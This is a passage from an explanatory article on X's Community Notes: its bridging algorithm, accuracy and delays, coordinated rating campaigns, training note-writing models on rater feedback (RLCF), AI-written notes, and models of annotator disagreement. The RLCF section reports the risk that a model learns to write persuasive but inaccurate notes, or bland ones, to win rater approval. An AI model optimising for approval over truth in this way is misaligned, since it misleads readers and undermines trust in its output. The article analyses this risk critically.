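X has kept the principle, but later versions of the code handle some topics separately and adjust for confidence, so 0.40 isn't the whole rule. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, mentions a further scoring pilot that X announced in November 2025 after complaints about slowness. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 notes still needed agreement among people who normally disagree,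 and in practice about ten ratings, before X displayed them.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The displayed notes seem fairly accurate. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others that found 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports less favourable results for health notes that raters had called helpful. Its language-model system classified 11.7% of them as irrelevant and 14.0% as incorrect. Some of these classifications could be wrong, but the result fits the paper's suggestion that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour.

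Whether bridging made the notes better is less clear. Bertani and colleagues asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.155$). The sample also included notes the algorithm wouldn't have displayed, so the comparison doesn't directly test which rule selects better notes.

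Bertani and colleagues report that only about 13% of posts with at least one note have a displayed note, and that the note appears 26 hours after the post on average. Reposts on X have a half-life of about six hours. According to research that Alimohammadi and colleagues cite, a note attached within 12 hours roughly halves reposts, while one attached after 48 hours reduces them by less than 10%.

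*Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Of the posts Grok judged false, 25.4% had received a note flagging them, and 27.5% of those had a note displayed, or about 7% of all the posts it judged false. About 1.6% of the posts Grok judged true had a note displayed. Grok's verdicts are an imperfect standard. Also, more than a third of the notes displayed on "true" posts addressed issues such as framing or outdated details without disputing the main claim.

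Too few ratings may explain many of the missing notes. In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm withheld 1.3% of helpful notes when every rater rated every note, but consistently withheld over 40% in larger simulations. More ratings won't help with notes that one side firmly rejects. *The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, an institute that studies extremism and disinformation, argues that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarising topics.

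People can also exploit the rule. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost that status within about a day. The timing suggests that the request had an effect, though other raters may have contributed.

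### Rewarding raters for agreement

Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the algorithm's eventual verdicts. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after this change. The share of raters on the minority side of the spectrum fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers conclude that people in the minority had begun to anticipate the majority's verdict.

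Bertani and colleagues found a similar movement towards the centre after the earlier change to bridging, and suggest that the change encouraged people to look beyond their own side. Both studies are observational, and neither measures what raters privately believed. Raters' agreement has become better evidence that a note is accurate if they are judging notes more fairly, but worse evidence if they are guessing the verdict, like the paid raters in Munir and colleagues' review who learned to give the client's answer.

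Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency instead. Their method predicts each rating from the note, the rater's habits and how closely their viewpoints match, then measures how much the rater's actual ratings vary around those predictions. Each rater's weight is one divided by that variance, so someone with a variance of 0.04 counts four times as much as someone with 0.16. A rater can disagree with the majority and keep a high weight. The method predicted unseen ratings better than X's own method, but a predictable rater isn't necessarily a truthful one, since somebody who rejects every note from the other side would also be very predictable.

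### Training models to write notes

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using these ratings to train models that write notes. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). First, a reward model predicts how various types of user would rate a draft. The system then calculates the note term those ratings would produce, and that number becomes the reward. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which learns from citations.)

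The reward can favour different notes from those ordinary RLHF would favour. With the same 80 and 20 raters, suppose the reward model predicts that a blunt draft would win over 100% of the larger side and 20% of the smaller one, while a milder draft would win over 75% of each. The blunt draft has more support overall (84% against 75%), but its note term is lower (0.30 against 0.45), so RLCF would train the writer towards the milder draft.

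Bridging gives a low score to a blunt answer that raters on one side reject, and training on that score pushes the model away from the answer. This is useful if the answer is slanted, but if it is correct, the model learns to avoid a true statement. When X withholds a note, by contrast, the post stays as it was and X does not endorse the opposite claim. Bridging is therefore safer as a filter than as a reward for factual answers. A developer could train on statements that pass and send those that fail to people who can check the evidence.

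Li and colleagues warn that a model might learn to write inaccurate but persuasive notes that raters find helpful, or settle on bland notes that offend nobody. They suggest rewarding new styles and approaches as well as high predicted scores, which may make the notes less bland but would not make them more accurate. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

Something close to RLCF is now in use, though Miller and colleagues don't call it that. SpaceXAI's Community Writer includes a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data, including what people had previously found helpful. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, while using only 22% of raters' ratings. On posts where somebody else also proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time. AI writers have helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86% since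 they began in September 2025.

These are large gains in speed and coverage, but the extra training may not have caused them. The system also uses an ordinary version of Grok, selects promising posts, discards weak drafts and deletes notes that attract poor ratings. The figures also measure success by the same kind of ratings that guided the training, so they wouldn't show which notes were persuasive but wrong.

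Two other studies found mixed results for AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues describe a 2026 field test by Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker in which an AI writer was slower than people. Its notes were rated higher than people's after the researchers adjusted for how many people had seen each one. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 notes that a model drafted and volunteers helped to revise. The revisions made the notes more helpful, especially when a volunteer challenged the draft's main claim, which is some evidence that people catch substantive problems in the drafts. But X displayed these notes less often than notes written only by people or only by AI, partly because few volunteers took part.

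### Models that keep raters distinct

Bridging still produces one score for everyone. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts each rater's label separately and lets the developer decide whose predicted labels count. The model learns from the text, the individual rater and the rater's groups. The developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the model combines the labels it predicts for raters who fit that description.

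As Coyne notes, Gordon and colleagues argue that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so somebody has to choose whom to satisfy. Jury learning makes that choice explicit, which is useful for deciding what counts as toxic but much less suitable for facts. Suppose a model had learned perfectly how the mock jurors in *They Saw a Protest* answered when they believed they were watching an abortion clinic. A jury of ten egalitarian individualists and two hierarchical communitarians would give "blocked" about 70% of the vote. Swapping the sizes of the two groups would reduce that to 45%, so the developer's choice of jury would determine the model's answer about what happened at the door.

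A 2024 method by Shyam Ramesh and colleagues, which Coyne also describes, has a similar limitation. It prioritizes the groups whose preferences the model has so far fitted worst. That may be fair for matters of taste, but if a group's labels fit badly because its members deny an established fact, the method will train the model towards that denial.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent model that contains several small networks, called experts. For each rating, the model combines the text with information about the rater and their demographics, then uses the result to select two or three experts and blend their predictions. Experts can therefore specialise in how particular groups tend to judge.

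The researchers measured the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on five datasets. On 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, the new model had the lowest error for every demographic group, ahead of jury learning and several other methods. It also did best for nearly all groups on offensiveness and on ratings of doctors' communication with patients. On politeness, it only tied with the best models for some groups. It did worse than a fine-tuned language model on the chatbot safety conversations from DICES, where demographics predict little.

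Some of the improvement may come from recognising individual raters. In four of the datasets, between 85% and 92% of raters appeared in both the training and the test data, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that such overlap can make demographics look more useful than they are. The toxicity result is more persuasive because only 40% of raters appeared in both. None of the five tasks asked whether a claim was true.

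Xu and colleagues also tried to fill gaps in the rater pool by telling language models to answer as people with particular demographics. The table compares the best model's average error, from Llama 3.3, with that of a baseline that always gave the dataset's average rating.

| Task | Always give the average | Llama 3.3 with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Politeness | 0.85 | 0.93 |
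| Chatbot safety | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Doctors' communication | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Toxicity | 1.05 | 0.93 |

For politeness and doctors' communication, simulated ratings were further from people's real ratings than a single number given to every item would have been. Adding simulated ratings to the training data helped on offensiveness and safety, but not on doctors' communication, where ratings depend heavily on personal experience.

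Predicting a person's answer from their race or age can also reduce them to a stereotype. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend using simulated ratings sparingly, labelling them clearly and never substituting them for real people's ratings. On factual questions, a model that predicts a group will misread a certain kind of video may also assign that misreading to members who saw the video correctly.

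A developer can avoid some of this by predicting people's answers from their earlier labels. Community Notes already works this way, inferring a rater's viewpoint entirely from past ratings, but it doesn't count a person's ratings until they have made at least ten.
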